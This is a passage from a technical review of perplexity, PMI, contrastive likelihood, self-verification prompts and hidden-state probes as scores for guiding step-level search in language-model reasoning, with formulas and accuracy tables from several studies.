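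A closer precedent is Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), *Improve Agents without Retraining*, which shares three authors with the 2026 paper. They took programs already trained to play Atari games and let them look a few moves ahead before acting. This often lowered the score, in some games to the level of random play. They traced the problem to moves the program had rarely made in training, which led it to value their outcomes inaccurately. In one Breakout position, the program correctly moved left towards the falling ball without looking ahead, but moved right when it looked one move ahead, because it overrated the unfamiliar positions that followed.

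The mathematical model gave unfamiliar branches more noise than familiar ones. A noisier branch produces higher maximum values, so the search can choose it even when it is worse. Subtracting a penalty from the values of unfamiliar branches fixed the problem and more than doubled the score in several games.

The 2026 argument leaves out this difference in noise. Dalal and colleagues say explicitly that the overestimate doesn't depend on some candidates being noisier than others. They attribute it to selection itself, because a single sample's score has no upward bias but the score of a pool's winner does.

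### Noise alone can't make search worse than chance

The argument doesn't explain why wider search would lower accuracy. If $\Delta$ is zero, the score contains no information, so all 16 candidates are equally likely to get the top score, and the right one gets it 1 time in 16, or about 6%. Improving the right candidate's quality without changing the noise can only raise that chance. Under the paper's assumptions, the top-scored candidate is therefore never more likely to be wrong than one drawn at random from the same pool.

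The last column of this table follows directly from those assumptions.

| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Largest useful width by the formula | Chance that the top-scored of 16 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 26% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 42% |
| 2.33 | 4 | 70% |

At a ratio of 0.5, the formula rules out any beam search, even though choosing by score more than doubles the chance of picking the right candidate. Beam search at width 4 also keeps four candidates, and the right one would be among them about 42% of the time, compared with 25% if the four were chosen at random.

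The formula is flawed because it compares the right candidate with the best of the wrong ones. That comparison shows whether search will usually succeed, but not whether it does better than a single sample, which could just as easily be any of the 15 wrong candidates. Dalal and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that search picks a wrong candidate. At a ratio of 2.33 and a pool of 16, the limit is about 86%, while the actual probability is 30%. At the supposed maximum pool size, the limit reaches 100%, which rules nothing out, so it doesn't establish that search does harm in larger pools.

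The paper calls its limit conservative, since several candidates may be right and beam search keeps more than one. It says that search is guaranteed to help up to the predicted width and may still help beyond it. I think the mathematics supports this weaker claim much better than the paper's statement elsewhere that a wider beam "actively degrades performance".

Assuming exactly one right candidate also makes large pools look worse than they are, because the share of right candidates falls as the pool grows. It is more realistic to give every candidate the same chance $p$ of being right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability that the top-scored of $N$ independent candidates is right:

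$$P_N = N p\,\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G_c}\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right]$$

Here $G_c$ is the distribution of scores among correct candidates, and $H(Y)$ is the chance that a random candidate scores below $Y$. A correct candidate with score $Y$ is selected if all $N-1$ others score lower, which has probability $H(Y)^{N-1}$. If half of all candidates are correct and $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.5, accuracy is 50% for a single sample, 63% for a pool of 4 and 71% for a pool of 16. Accuracy keeps rising with pool size, even though the score is very noisy.

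Iyengar shows that as the pool grows, accuracy approaches the share of right candidates among the very highest scores. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply if most of those candidates are wrong. In the earlier example with one right candidate, if the gap is 0.5 and the wrong candidates' scores are twice as noisy as the right one's, the top-scoring candidate of 16 is right less than 2% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Essentially the same problem occurred in the Atari games.

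Research on reward models, which people train to predict human preferences, offers similar evidence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and selected or trained responses to score well on the smaller ones. As this optimization continued, the large model's scores for the responses first rose and then fell. Dalal and colleagues cite this decline as consistent with their mechanism.

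But Gao and colleagues considered independent noise as an explanation and rejected it. If true quality $X$ and noise $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a response with score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

More noise makes the last fraction smaller, so quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. They suggest the fall happens because strong selection finds responses unlike the reward model's training data, where its score no longer tracks quality. For instance, a reward model that has learned to associate length with quality may keep giving longer responses higher scores well past the point where extra length is useful.

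The argument also fails if the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. When such errors are independent of true quality, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives results no better than average. The effort of selecting is then completely wasted, but it doesn't make the results worse than average.

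So if perplexity-guided search really lowers accuracy, perplexity must in some way be biased towards wrong paths. Wrong paths could have lower perplexity on average, or their perplexities could vary more, which would put them at the extremes. Perplexity is fixed for a given text and model, so the noise in the theory is everything besides quality that affects perplexity, and some of those factors could well correlate with errors.

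Dalal and colleagues also propose subtracting the estimated amount of overestimation from the top score. In the Atari work, a penalty changed the ranking because it applied only to the noisier branches. If all candidates are equally noisy, there is no reason to penalise one more than another, so a correction could at most tell the search when to ignore the scorer and keep a single sample. They haven't tested it.

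### Perplexity against a PRM in the same search

The experiment used MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. Dalal and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at beam widths from 1 to 4 and a temperature of 0.7, with three random seeds for each setting. At width 1, the model writes one step after another with no selection. Traces could have up to 24 steps. The researchers scored each model's text by its perplexity under that same model, and in a second set of runs they used the Math-Shepherd PRM instead.

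The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over subjects, with standard errors.

| Model and score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 71.4 ± 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 1.5 | 58.5 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 41.0 ± 2.1 | 38.5 ± 2.7 |
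| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.3 | 73.9 ± 1.4 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 63.4 ± 1.8 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B, PRM | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 50.8 ± 3.3 | 47.9 ± 3.6 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |

When perplexity guided the search, increasing the width from 1 to 4 changed accuracy by +0.1 points for Qwen, −5.4 for Llama and −3.9 for Mistral. With the PRM, the best gains were 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points, respectively.

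Searching with perplexity raised accuracy by no more than 0.1 points in any of the nine comparisons with width 1, even though the search examined up to 16 candidates at every step. Qwen's results are consistent with perplexity giving almost no useful information about which step to choose, which would leave accuracy unchanged.

The evidence for an actual loss is weaker. If we treat the two widths as independent, Llama's drop of 5.4 points has a standard error of about 3.6, and Mistral's drop of 3.9 points has one of about 3.1, so either could be due to chance. On the same assumption, the average change over the three models is −3.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. The PRM's average gain is 6.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9, so the gains are better established than the losses.

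These calculations are rough. The standard errors include differences between subjects as well as between seeds, and the subjects are the same at every width, so comparing the widths subject by subject might be more precise. Dalal and colleagues plot the results for each subject but don't report such a test. My guess is that the losses for Llama and Mistral are more likely real than not. If they are real, the kind of noise in the paper's theory didn't cause them.

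The results also don't test the formula, which would require measuring $\Delta/\sigma$ for each scorer, predicting the best width, and checking the prediction. Dalal and colleagues say that neither $\Delta$ nor $\sigma$ is directly observable, and they use the accuracy results to infer a maximum width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. They suggest estimating the ratio from the scores of right and wrong candidates on labelled problems, but don't report doing so.

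Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. When they used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts, accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam widened. They also compared beam search with eight beams to a majority vote over eight traces, using seven models on four test sets. Voting was more accurate in 24 of the 28 comparisons and beam search in two. On AIME24, the largest Qwen3 model scored 83.3% with voting and 33.3% with beam search.

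This makes it less likely that the failure is limited to small models. However, Agarwal and colleagues appear to have used ordinary beam search, which extends texts token by token and compares them far more often than once per reasoning step. Beam search is a harsher test of the model's probabilities than step-level search, so its failure doesn't show whether choosing occasionally between whole steps would help.

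### A closer look at biology

To see how individual searches fail, Dalal and colleagues examined Mistral's results on high-school biology, where accuracy fell from 63.0% at width 1 to 59.7% at width 4. In the second round of one search, the best-scored of 12 candidates had a reward of −3.0405 and led to C, a wrong answer. The next had a reward of −3.0496 and led to A, the right answer. The search chose C by a margin of 0.009.

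The tiny margin can't fully explain why the log marks the runner-up as rejected. A search of width 4 keeps the four best candidates, so the runner-up should have survived. Both candidates already had answers, so this may have been the choice of a final answer rather than an ordinary round of the search.

They then looked at 25 questions that the model got right at width 1 and wrong at width 4. The wrong trace from the wider search consistently had lower perplexity than the right trace from the single sample. In the four cases they list, the right traces have rewards from −3.70 to −6.71, and the wrong traces have rewards from −2.19 to −2.84. Dalal and colleagues call this pattern "reward inversion".

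This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wider search selects for low perplexity. Its traces should usually have lower perplexity than an unselected sample, whether they are right or wrong. We would expect the same gap on questions where width 4 succeeded and width 1 failed. Selecting with any other scorer, including a good one, would probably produce a similar gap in that scorer's scores. Comparing right and wrong candidates from the same pool would be more informative.

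The third piece of evidence is that the two best scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of all 2,770 selections in this subject, which Dalal and colleagues describe as close to random selection. They recommend checking these margins in a small trial run, since this needs no answer key. They also suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions before running a wider search, which seems like good advice regardless of the theory.

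Small margins are hard to interpret on their own, though. The two best candidates may be equally right or equally wrong, in which case it doesn't matter which one is chosen. Any scorer will also often give the top two of 16 candidates similar scores, and Dalal and colleagues report no corresponding figure for the PRM.

### The search scored the whole text

The search in this study used the perplexity of the whole text as its score. The new step is often only a small part of that text, so even a large difference between two steps barely changes the score.

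Suppose the candidates share $T$ tokens of earlier text, and each adds a step of $m$ tokens. If the steps differ by $\delta$ in average log-probability, the averages over the whole text differ by

$$\frac{m}{T+m}\,\delta$$

If two 50-token steps follow the same 500 tokens and differ by 0.3 in average log-probability per token, the difference shrinks to about 0.03 when averaged over the whole text. The less confident step has a perplexity about 35% higher, but the perplexity of the whole text is less than 3% higher. After 2,000 shared tokens, the difference in the average is about 0.007. We should therefore expect many margins below 0.1 even if the steps' own perplexities are far apart.

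The rewards in the case study may not be on this scale. Dalal and colleagues describe them as negative log-perplexities, but a reward of −6.71 would then mean a perplexity of about 820, which is implausibly high for text that a model largely wrote itself. The rewards look more like ordinary perplexities with a minus sign. That would not change the ranking, and at a perplexity of about 3, a difference of 0.03 in average log-probability would still give a margin below 0.1.

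Dilution can change the ranking when a beam search compares candidates from different traces. It doesn't change the ranking of steps that have the same length and continue the same trace, because it shrinks all their differences equally. Suppose trace A has 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.50, and trace B has 500 tokens at −0.55. The next 50-token step averages −0.60 in A and −0.30 in B. Averaged over the whole text, A still scores higher, at −0.51 against −0.53. A small early advantage can outweigh the step the search is supposed to judge, and all the surviving candidates may soon descend from one trace.

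A step's length also affects the score, because a model usually assigns lower probability per token to a question somebody else wrote than to its own reasoning. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5. Adding a 20-token step that averages −0.2 brings the average for the whole text to −1.38, while adding an 80-token step that averages −0.3 brings it to −1.16. The longer step scores higher, although the model is less confident in it, because it adds more tokens that raise the average.

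A score that favours length could produce the bias towards wrong paths that a real loss requires. Agarwal and colleagues compared short and long traces on the same problems and found that short traces were more accurate for the two models without special training in reasoning. On the easier problems, one of these models, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, was right in 90% of its short traces and 52% of its long ones. If the three models on MR-BEN behave similarly, a score that favours length would favour errors, even if the perplexity of each new step were a perfectly good guide. This is only a hypothesis, since Dalal and colleagues don't report the lengths of the traces.

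The comparison with the PRM is also less direct than it appears. The search used the PRM's probability that each candidate's latest step was correct, whereas perplexity was averaged over the entire text. I expect the PRM would still have outperformed new-step perplexity, but it is unclear by how much.

There is still solid evidence that choosing among 4 to 16 candidates by the perplexity of the whole text, with no vote at the end, didn't improve three small models. That counts against using whole-text perplexity to choose steps, as Jiang and colleagues do when they generate training data. It is much weaker evidence against using the perplexity of each step on its own, as Guided by Gut does. A test of that method would use the same models and questions but average over only the new step's tokens. The result might still be poor, since Guided by Gut's own accuracy dropped at wider beams.

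Dalal and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Real candidates vary in quality and don't divide into one right answer and many equally wrong ones. They tested only models of about 7 billion parameters, at a single temperature. They stopped at width 4 because one subject with one seed took about a week on an A100 GPU at that width, so they couldn't find the point at which the PRM stops helping. Perplexity was the only training-free score they tried, and they say others, such as self-certainty, may have a better signal-to-noise ratio.

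## The case that the model knows more than its perplexity shows

Perplexity could be a poor step score even if the model has much information about which steps are sound. It reduces everything the model computes for a step to one number, which depends on wording as well as content. Ma and colleagues believe the model has this information but that a better measure is needed, and they propose a training-free adjustment called MIRA. Other researchers have compared two probabilities for the same step, taken probabilities from a larger model, asked the model to check its own work, or trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations. Unlike the fine-tuning in Guided by Gut, these methods leave the model unchanged.

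### Subtracting what would be likely anyway

Some sentences are likely in almost any solution. A model may give very low perplexity to "Let's look at what we know", although the sentence does nothing to answer the question. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MITS*, try to cancel out this generic likelihood. Their method, Mutual Information Tree Search, scores a step by how much the question raises its probability. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a question $q$ and a step $s_n$ that follows steps $s_1$ to $s_{n-1}$,

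$$\text{PMI}(s_n) = \log p(s_n \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{n-1}) - \log p(s_n \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{n-1})$$

The model processes each candidate twice, once with the question in its context and once without. A trace's score is the average pointwise mutual information (PMI) of its steps.

Here are two possible first steps for the canteen problem, with invented probabilities. Suppose each step has ten tokens.

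| Candidate first step | Perplexity | Log-probability with question | Log-probability without question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let's look at what we know | 1.22 | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0.4 |
| One tenth of 40 is 4, so 4 are absent | 1.35 | −3.0 | −15.0 | 12.0 |

The generic sentence has lower perplexity, but the calculation has much higher PMI, because hardly anyone would open a solution with those numbers without having seen the question.

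PMI measures how closely a step depends on the question, not whether the step is sound. The faulty step "Three quarters of 40 is 30, so 30 are in the classroom" takes its numbers from the question, so its PMI could be as high as a sound step's. A sound late step can have a low PMI, because once the trace contains 36 and 27, "36 − 27 = 9" is fairly predictable with or without the question.

Li and colleagues noticed that the PMI of a step is usually positive, so adding up the PMI of all the steps favours long traces. Averaging over steps raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 65.9% to 68.5% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. But the method still adds up log-probabilities within each step, so it may favour long steps.

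The full method raised the same model's accuracy on StrategyQA to 68.5%, from 47.3% with a single trace and 56.1% with a majority vote over 32 traces. Part of that gain comes from a final vote weighted by PMI. When Li and colleagues instead took the trace with the highest PMI, accuracy was 63.3%, well above the majority vote. On CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, the highest-PMI trace was only about as accurate as the majority vote, at 74.8% against 74.7%.

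There is less evidence that PMI helps to choose steps during the search. When Li and colleagues kept every branch instead of pruning by PMI, the search was more accurate in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the two versions were within 0.3 points of each other on average. Pruning by PMI therefore seems to save computation without losing much accuracy, but it doesn't seem to help the search find better answers. The main experiments also lack the most relevant control, the same search scored by ordinary log-probability, so we can't tell how much the subtraction in PMI contributes.

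The method needs no training and can run on a single model, but its tree search took 64 seconds per question, compared with under 3 seconds for majority voting. rStar, a rival search method that simulates how each branch might continue, took 816 seconds and was 3 points less accurate.

### Scoring with a larger model's probabilities

Li and colleagues also used one model to write the steps and another to compute the PMI. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a 3-billion-parameter writer reached 86.8% accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer and 90.6% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Perhaps the problem with perplexity is partly that small models score steps poorly.

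Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, take this idea much further. A small model samples 8, 16 or 32 candidate continuations, each normally 20 tokens long. A large model scores them without writing anything, and the search appends the best one and repeats. The simpler of their two scores is the large model's average log-probability per token, which ranks candidates exactly as its perplexity does. The other subtracts the small model's average:

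$$S(c) = \ell_{\text{large}}(c) - \ell_{\text{small}}(c)$$

Suppose chunk A averages −0.30 under the large model and −0.25 under the small one, while chunk B averages −0.35 and −0.60. A scores higher under the large model alone, but subtracting the small model's average from the large model's gives −0.05 for A and +0.25 for B, so the contrastive score selects B. Like PMI, this score discounts text that was likely anyway, but it uses the small model's probabilities to measure how likely the text was.

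The table shows accuracy with 32 candidates or traces. The two Qwen models have 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the two Llama models have 1 billion and 70 billion.

| Method | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, Qwen | GSM8K, Llama | MATH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, majority vote | 79.7% | 63.0% | 56.0% | 36.0% |
| Best finished trace by large model's likelihood | 80.7% | 52.6% | 60.2% | 32.2% |
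| Best chunks by large model's likelihood | 90.4% | 67.4% | 81.2% | 44.2% |
| Best chunks by contrastive score | 92.5% | 68.8% | 83.9% | 46.4% |
| Best steps by a 72-billion-parameter PRM | 92.3% | 69.8% | 77.3% | 46.8% |
| Large model writing one trace itself | 94.8% | 78.0% | 95.1% | 68.0% |

The contrastive score, which needed no training, did about as well as a very large PRM, and did better on GSM8K with the Llama pair. Accuracy also rose with the number of candidates. On GSM8K, the Llama pair went from 71.3% with 8 candidates to 83.9% with 32. Dalal and colleagues found no such gain when small models' own perplexity guided the search, so a likelihood score from a better model can benefit from more candidates.

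The large model's likelihood was much less useful for choosing among finished traces. On MATH with the Qwen pair, accuracy fell from 55.8% with 8 traces to 52.6% with 32, while majority voting improved. Chegini and Feizi conclude that timing is the bottleneck, since by the end all the traces may contain errors that scoring can't fix. That can't be the whole explanation, because majority voting over traces from the same small model gave the right answer more often.

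They chose fixed-length chunks because the large model gave longer reasoning steps a higher average probability per token. Any search that compares the perplexity of whole steps may therefore favor longer ones. But their evidence comes from steps in different solutions, where content and difficulty also vary, and they didn't run the search with natural steps to see how much accuracy it would lose.

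It is also unclear whether these results show much about detecting errors. If the chunks were one token long and the small model supplied enough candidates, choosing by the large model's likelihood would reproduce what the large model would have written. With 20-token chunks, the search still pulls the text towards the solution that is most likely under the large model. That solution is usually better, so accuracy rises even if the likelihood doesn't identify faulty steps. Chegini and Feizi didn't test choosing chunks by the small model's own likelihood, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on the large model.

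The method is training-free because it doesn't require training a scorer. But the large model must be in memory, and it has to process roughly 5,800 candidate tokens to produce a typical 173-token GSM8K solution from pools of 32. It can process them in parallel, which is faster than generating the same number. The large model was still more accurate on its own in all four columns. The gap was small with a 7-billion-parameter writer and a 72-billion-parameter scorer, where the contrastive search averaged 63.7% over five benchmarks, almost equal to the large model's 64.1%. Majority voting averaged 60.1% and PRM-guided search 65.2%.

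### Asking the model to check each step

A model can also answer a direct question about a step. In 2023, Xie and colleagues asked Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a multiple-choice question about whether each step was correct, and used the probability of the answer "correct" as a second score. They multiplied it by the probability of generating the step, giving both equal weight. The steps were lines of Python, so the computer did the arithmetic and most of the remaining errors were in the reasoning.

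On GSM8K, a single program without search was right 72.0% of the time. Search guided by generation probability alone reached 77.1%, search guided by the check alone reached 74.5%, and search guided by both reached 80.2%. The separate gains of 5.1 and 2.5 points nearly add up to the combined gain of 8.2, which suggests that the two scores capture different things. It is slightly uncertain which score produced which gain, because the paper's main formula and its appendix assign the exponents in opposite ways. The figures here follow the labels in the paper's description of the experiment.

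The check distinguished correct finished solutions from incorrect ones better than generation probability did, although it was less useful in the search. Xie and colleagues observed that it was better at finding logical errors, while generation probability mostly tracked how predictable the text was. But superficial details could also affect the check's scores. In one example, it gave low scores to a correct program with awkward variable names.

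The checks took a lot of compute. The combined search used about 27,700 tokens per problem, while majority voting over programs used 7,400 and reached 80.4%. In later tests with Llama 2, using roughly equal compute, the search scored 46.1% on GSM8K and voting scored 41.8%, but the search did slightly worse on two commonsense tests. The method needs no training, though Xie and colleagues wrote example evaluations by hand for the prompts.

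In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, Vacareanu, Pratik and colleagues (2024) split the check into more specific questions. They asked Falcon-40B whether each step was relevant and whether it contradicted earlier steps. For mathematics, the model also extracted any calculations so that a program could check them. They combined these scores with the step's perplexity, which they weighted twice as heavily as any other score, and used the total to choose one of 40 finished traces.

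| How the trace was chosen | GSM8K | Date puzzles | StrategyQA | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.2% | 55.8% | 56.0% | 58.7% |
| Step perplexity alone | 41.5% | 64.1% | 60.0% | 73.4% |
| Checks alone | 43.4% | 63.5% | 56.0% | 52.7% |
| Perplexity and checks | 45.9% | 69.1% | 57.2% | 64.0% |

Perplexity matched or beat the checks on three of these four tasks, and adding the checks to it lowered accuracy on StrategyQA and coin flips. In the coin problems, the relevance check often gave low scores to steps in which somebody did not flip the coin, even though those steps matter. On GSM8K, leaving out the relevance check raised accuracy from 45.9% to 48.0%. So whether a prompted check improves on perplexity depends heavily on the question and the task.

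Vacareanu and colleagues used these scores to choose among complete traces, and also tried scoring only the beginning of each trace. Scoring the first two steps beat random choice on all nine of their datasets, but on GSM8K it gave an accuracy of only 32.9%, against 45.9% with all steps. Early steps contained some useful information, but much less than a search would need. The whole study took about ten weeks on a machine with eight GPUs, partly because the model repeated each check several times to reduce noise.

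### When the model states its own confidence

Having the model write a confidence figure after each step takes less compute than running a separate check, but it works very badly. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, Theron (2026) had four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and write two confidence percentages after every step, one for the step itself and one for the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each faulty solution. In a blind audit of 30 solutions, its answer matched the author's in 28.

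At the first error, the models' average confidence in the step was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Confidence in the partial solution dropped by at least ten points at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

Theron also measured how well this confidence separated the steps before the first error from that error and everything after it. Later steps are more likely to come after an error, so a score based only on the step's number had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. When Theron removed this effect by comparing only steps with the same number, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.561, so a search that pruned branches by it would choose almost at random.

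Theron didn't test output probabilities, so this doesn't show that they are equally uninformative. The software could have supplied token log-probabilities without extra computation, but the paper leaves that comparison to future work, along with a separate checking pass like the one Xie and colleagues used. The paper suggests that a model's probabilities might reflect uncertainty that its written percentage doesn't.

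The models did respond to doubt supplied from outside. Setting the stated confidence at the first error to 10% instead of 95% raised the share of solutions that recovered by 3.7 to 22.5 points. But the same change after a sound step made the models abandon some correct solutions and lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 18.1 points. Low stated confidence makes the models reconsider sound steps as well as mistaken ones, so they still need a reliable way to find the error.

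### Training a probe on internal states

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence that a model's computations contain unused information. They left the language model unchanged and trained a probe, a small neural network that takes the model's hidden states (the vectors its layers pass along) as input. The probe processes the vectors for each token in a step, averages them over the step and estimates the probability that the step is correct. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion in the larger process reward models (PRMs) they tested.

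The training data were about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model under study labelled each step. The labelling model had access to the reference answer, so even the self-labelled version depended on problems with known answers.

Ni and colleagues measured how well each score detected faulty steps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning. They used PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a score detects more of the faulty steps with fewer false alarms. Perfect detection gives 1, and guessing gives roughly the proportion of steps that are faulty, so the baseline differs between datasets.

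| Score | MATH | GSM8K | Trip planning | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.524 | 0.125 |
| Perplexity | 0.205 | 0.099 | 0.519 | 0.228 |
| Self-certainty | 0.213 | 0.101 | 0.516 | 0.243 |
| Model's probability that the step is true | 0.164 | 0.059 | 0.535 | 0.263 |
| Probe on hidden states, self-labelled | 0.558 | 0.673 | 0.799 | 0.553 |
| Best PRM for each dataset | 0.586 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.518 |

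Perplexity was only slightly better than guessing on MATH and no better on trip planning. Asking the model for a verdict and reading its probability didn't help in mathematics either, so the gains from checking in 2023 look less general. The probe was trained only on mathematics, but it came close to the best PRM there and beat it on the other two tasks.

This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about soundness. It doesn't quite show that the model had already evaluated the step, because the probe could be using the model's representation of the text to evaluate the step itself, as a PRM does. The probe's small size and its success outside mathematics make it less likely that the probe learned the whole task from scratch, but they don't rule this out.

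A second version used attention weights and the raw scores of the most likely next tokens instead of hidden states. It reached 0.529 on MATH, far above perplexity. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the token scores rather than attention, but the result shows that perplexity misses a lot of information that is available without the hidden states.

In beam search with up to 25 candidates per round, some version of the probe was at least as accurate as the two PRMs on all seven datasets. But on MATH, every beam search scored between 81.8% and 90.3%, while a single ordinary sample scored 92.4% in the best-of-10 experiment. If both experiments used the same problems, beam search lowered accuracy on MATH even with the better scorers. Ni and colleagues left perplexity out of the beam-search comparison because it did so poorly at finding faulty steps, so there is no direct test of how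 much better search works with the probe than with perplexity.

One best-of-10 test, with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, included perplexity. Perplexity and the probe both averaged 60.6% over five datasets, with the probe ahead in mathematics and perplexity ahead in science questions. The perplexity figures may be a copying error, because a different score has exactly the same results on every dataset. If they are right, a much better detector of faulty steps doesn't always choose better finished answers.

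The probe has to be trained, which took four GPU-hours. Ni and colleagues put the cost of labels at $200 in one passage and over $2,000 in another. Each language model needs its own probe, and users need access to the model's internal states, which commercial services generally don't provide.

### Whether the extra cost defeats the purpose

One objection is that all these methods give up some of perplexity's appeal. PMI needs a second pass over every candidate, the checks need more prompts, chunk scoring needs a much larger model, and the probe needs labelled data. Anyone willing to meet these requirements could download an existing PRM instead.

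Vacareanu and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether models can detect their own mistakes, even inefficiently. Chegini and Feizi point out that their scorer needs no step labels. Ni and colleagues report that a probe is hundreds of times smaller than a typical PRM and was 2.6 to 25 times faster in their tests, and they suggest sharing trained probes for popular models so that most users wouldn't have to train one.

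The reply is most convincing for the probe, because most of the work it requires is done only once per model. It is weakest for chunk scoring, since anyone who can run the large model could often get a better answer by using it to write the solution.

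## Does perplexity separate sound steps from faulty ones?

Several groups have measured how well perplexity ranks labelled reasoning steps, without running a search. In most of these tests, perplexity does somewhat better than guessing on easy problems and little or no better on hard ones. However, one study reports strong agreement between a model's log-probabilities and the scores of a process reward model (PRM).

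### Three models on three sets of problems

Ma and colleagues built AutoMeco, a test framework in which a model solves a problem in numbered steps and a PRM, here Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, labels each step. They compared the labels with scores computed from the solving model's own probabilities. They used the first 250 problems of GSM8K, all of MATH500, and MinervaMATH, which has 272 problems at undergraduate or Olympiad level. The table gives the AUROC of step perplexity.

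| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | MinervaMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.612 | 0.578 | 0.530 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.657 | 0.638 | 0.575 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.689 | 0.564 | 0.540 |

All nine figures are above 0.5, but each model's figure falls as the problems get harder. Perplexity is therefore a weaker guide on hard problems, where a single trace often fails and a search is most useful.

The study's "PPL" score uses the most likely token at each position. Ma and colleagues describe the generation as greedy, so these should be the same tokens the model generated, and the score should rank steps exactly as ordinary new-step perplexity does, which is the version Guided by Gut uses. However, the study's steps differ from those in a search, which must be sampled randomly.

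Some of the figures are imprecise because faulty steps were rare. Qwen generated 1,266 steps on GSM8K, and its published error rates are multiples of 1/54, which implies that only 54 counted as faulty. If we treat steps as independent, the AUROC of 0.612 has a standard error of about 0.04. By the same reasoning, MinervaMATH had about 167 faulty steps and a standard error of about 0.02, so its AUROC of 0.530 is barely distinguishable from guessing.

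Ma and colleagues also report how many faulty steps pass a perplexity filter when the cut-off is set to let through 95% of sound steps. A score with no information would let through 95% of the faulty steps too. Perplexity let through between 84% and 98%, depending on the model and the problems. For Qwen on GSM8K the rate was 90.7%, so the filter would remove 5 of the 54 faulty steps along with about 60 sound ones. On the two harder sets, Qwen's rates were 95.6% and 97.6%, so discarding steps at random would have worked at least as well. These results are a problem for any method that prunes branches whenever confidence falls below a threshold. AUROC is a fairer measure for beam search, which compares candidates and doesn't need a fixed cut-off.

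A third measure appears more favorable to perplexity. Ma and colleagues ranked Qwen's steps by perplexity and by the PRM's score, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.50 on GSM8K, 0.24 on MATH500 and 0.26 on MinervaMATH. These figures seem to leave out the steps that the PRM was unsure about, which should make the task easier. On GSM8K that leaves 1,127 correct steps and 17 wrong ones, so the correlation mostly reflects how the two scores order the correct steps, and it could be 0.50 even if perplexity were poor at spotting errors.

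Results from the other two models show how loosely the measures are connected. Llama's correlation on GSM8K was 0.10, although its AUROC there was higher than Qwen's. Mistral's correlation was 0.32 on GSM8K but 0.05 and 0.03 on the harder sets.

Entropy and the average maximum probability, which are also computed from output probabilities, did about as well as perplexity, each within 0.03 of its AUROC in all nine cases. The study also included two versions of chain-of-embedding, a training-free score that measures how a step's hidden states change from one layer to the next. The better version had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.72 and beat perplexity in seven of the nine cases, but it was far worse for Mistral on GSM8K.

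### How much noise an AUROC implies

These results also supply a number that was missing from the argument about noise. Dalal and colleagues put the ratio of the quality gap to the noise, $\Delta/\sigma$, far below 1 for perplexity, but didn't measure it. If the scores of sound and faulty steps follow normal distributions with the same spread, as their model assumes, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

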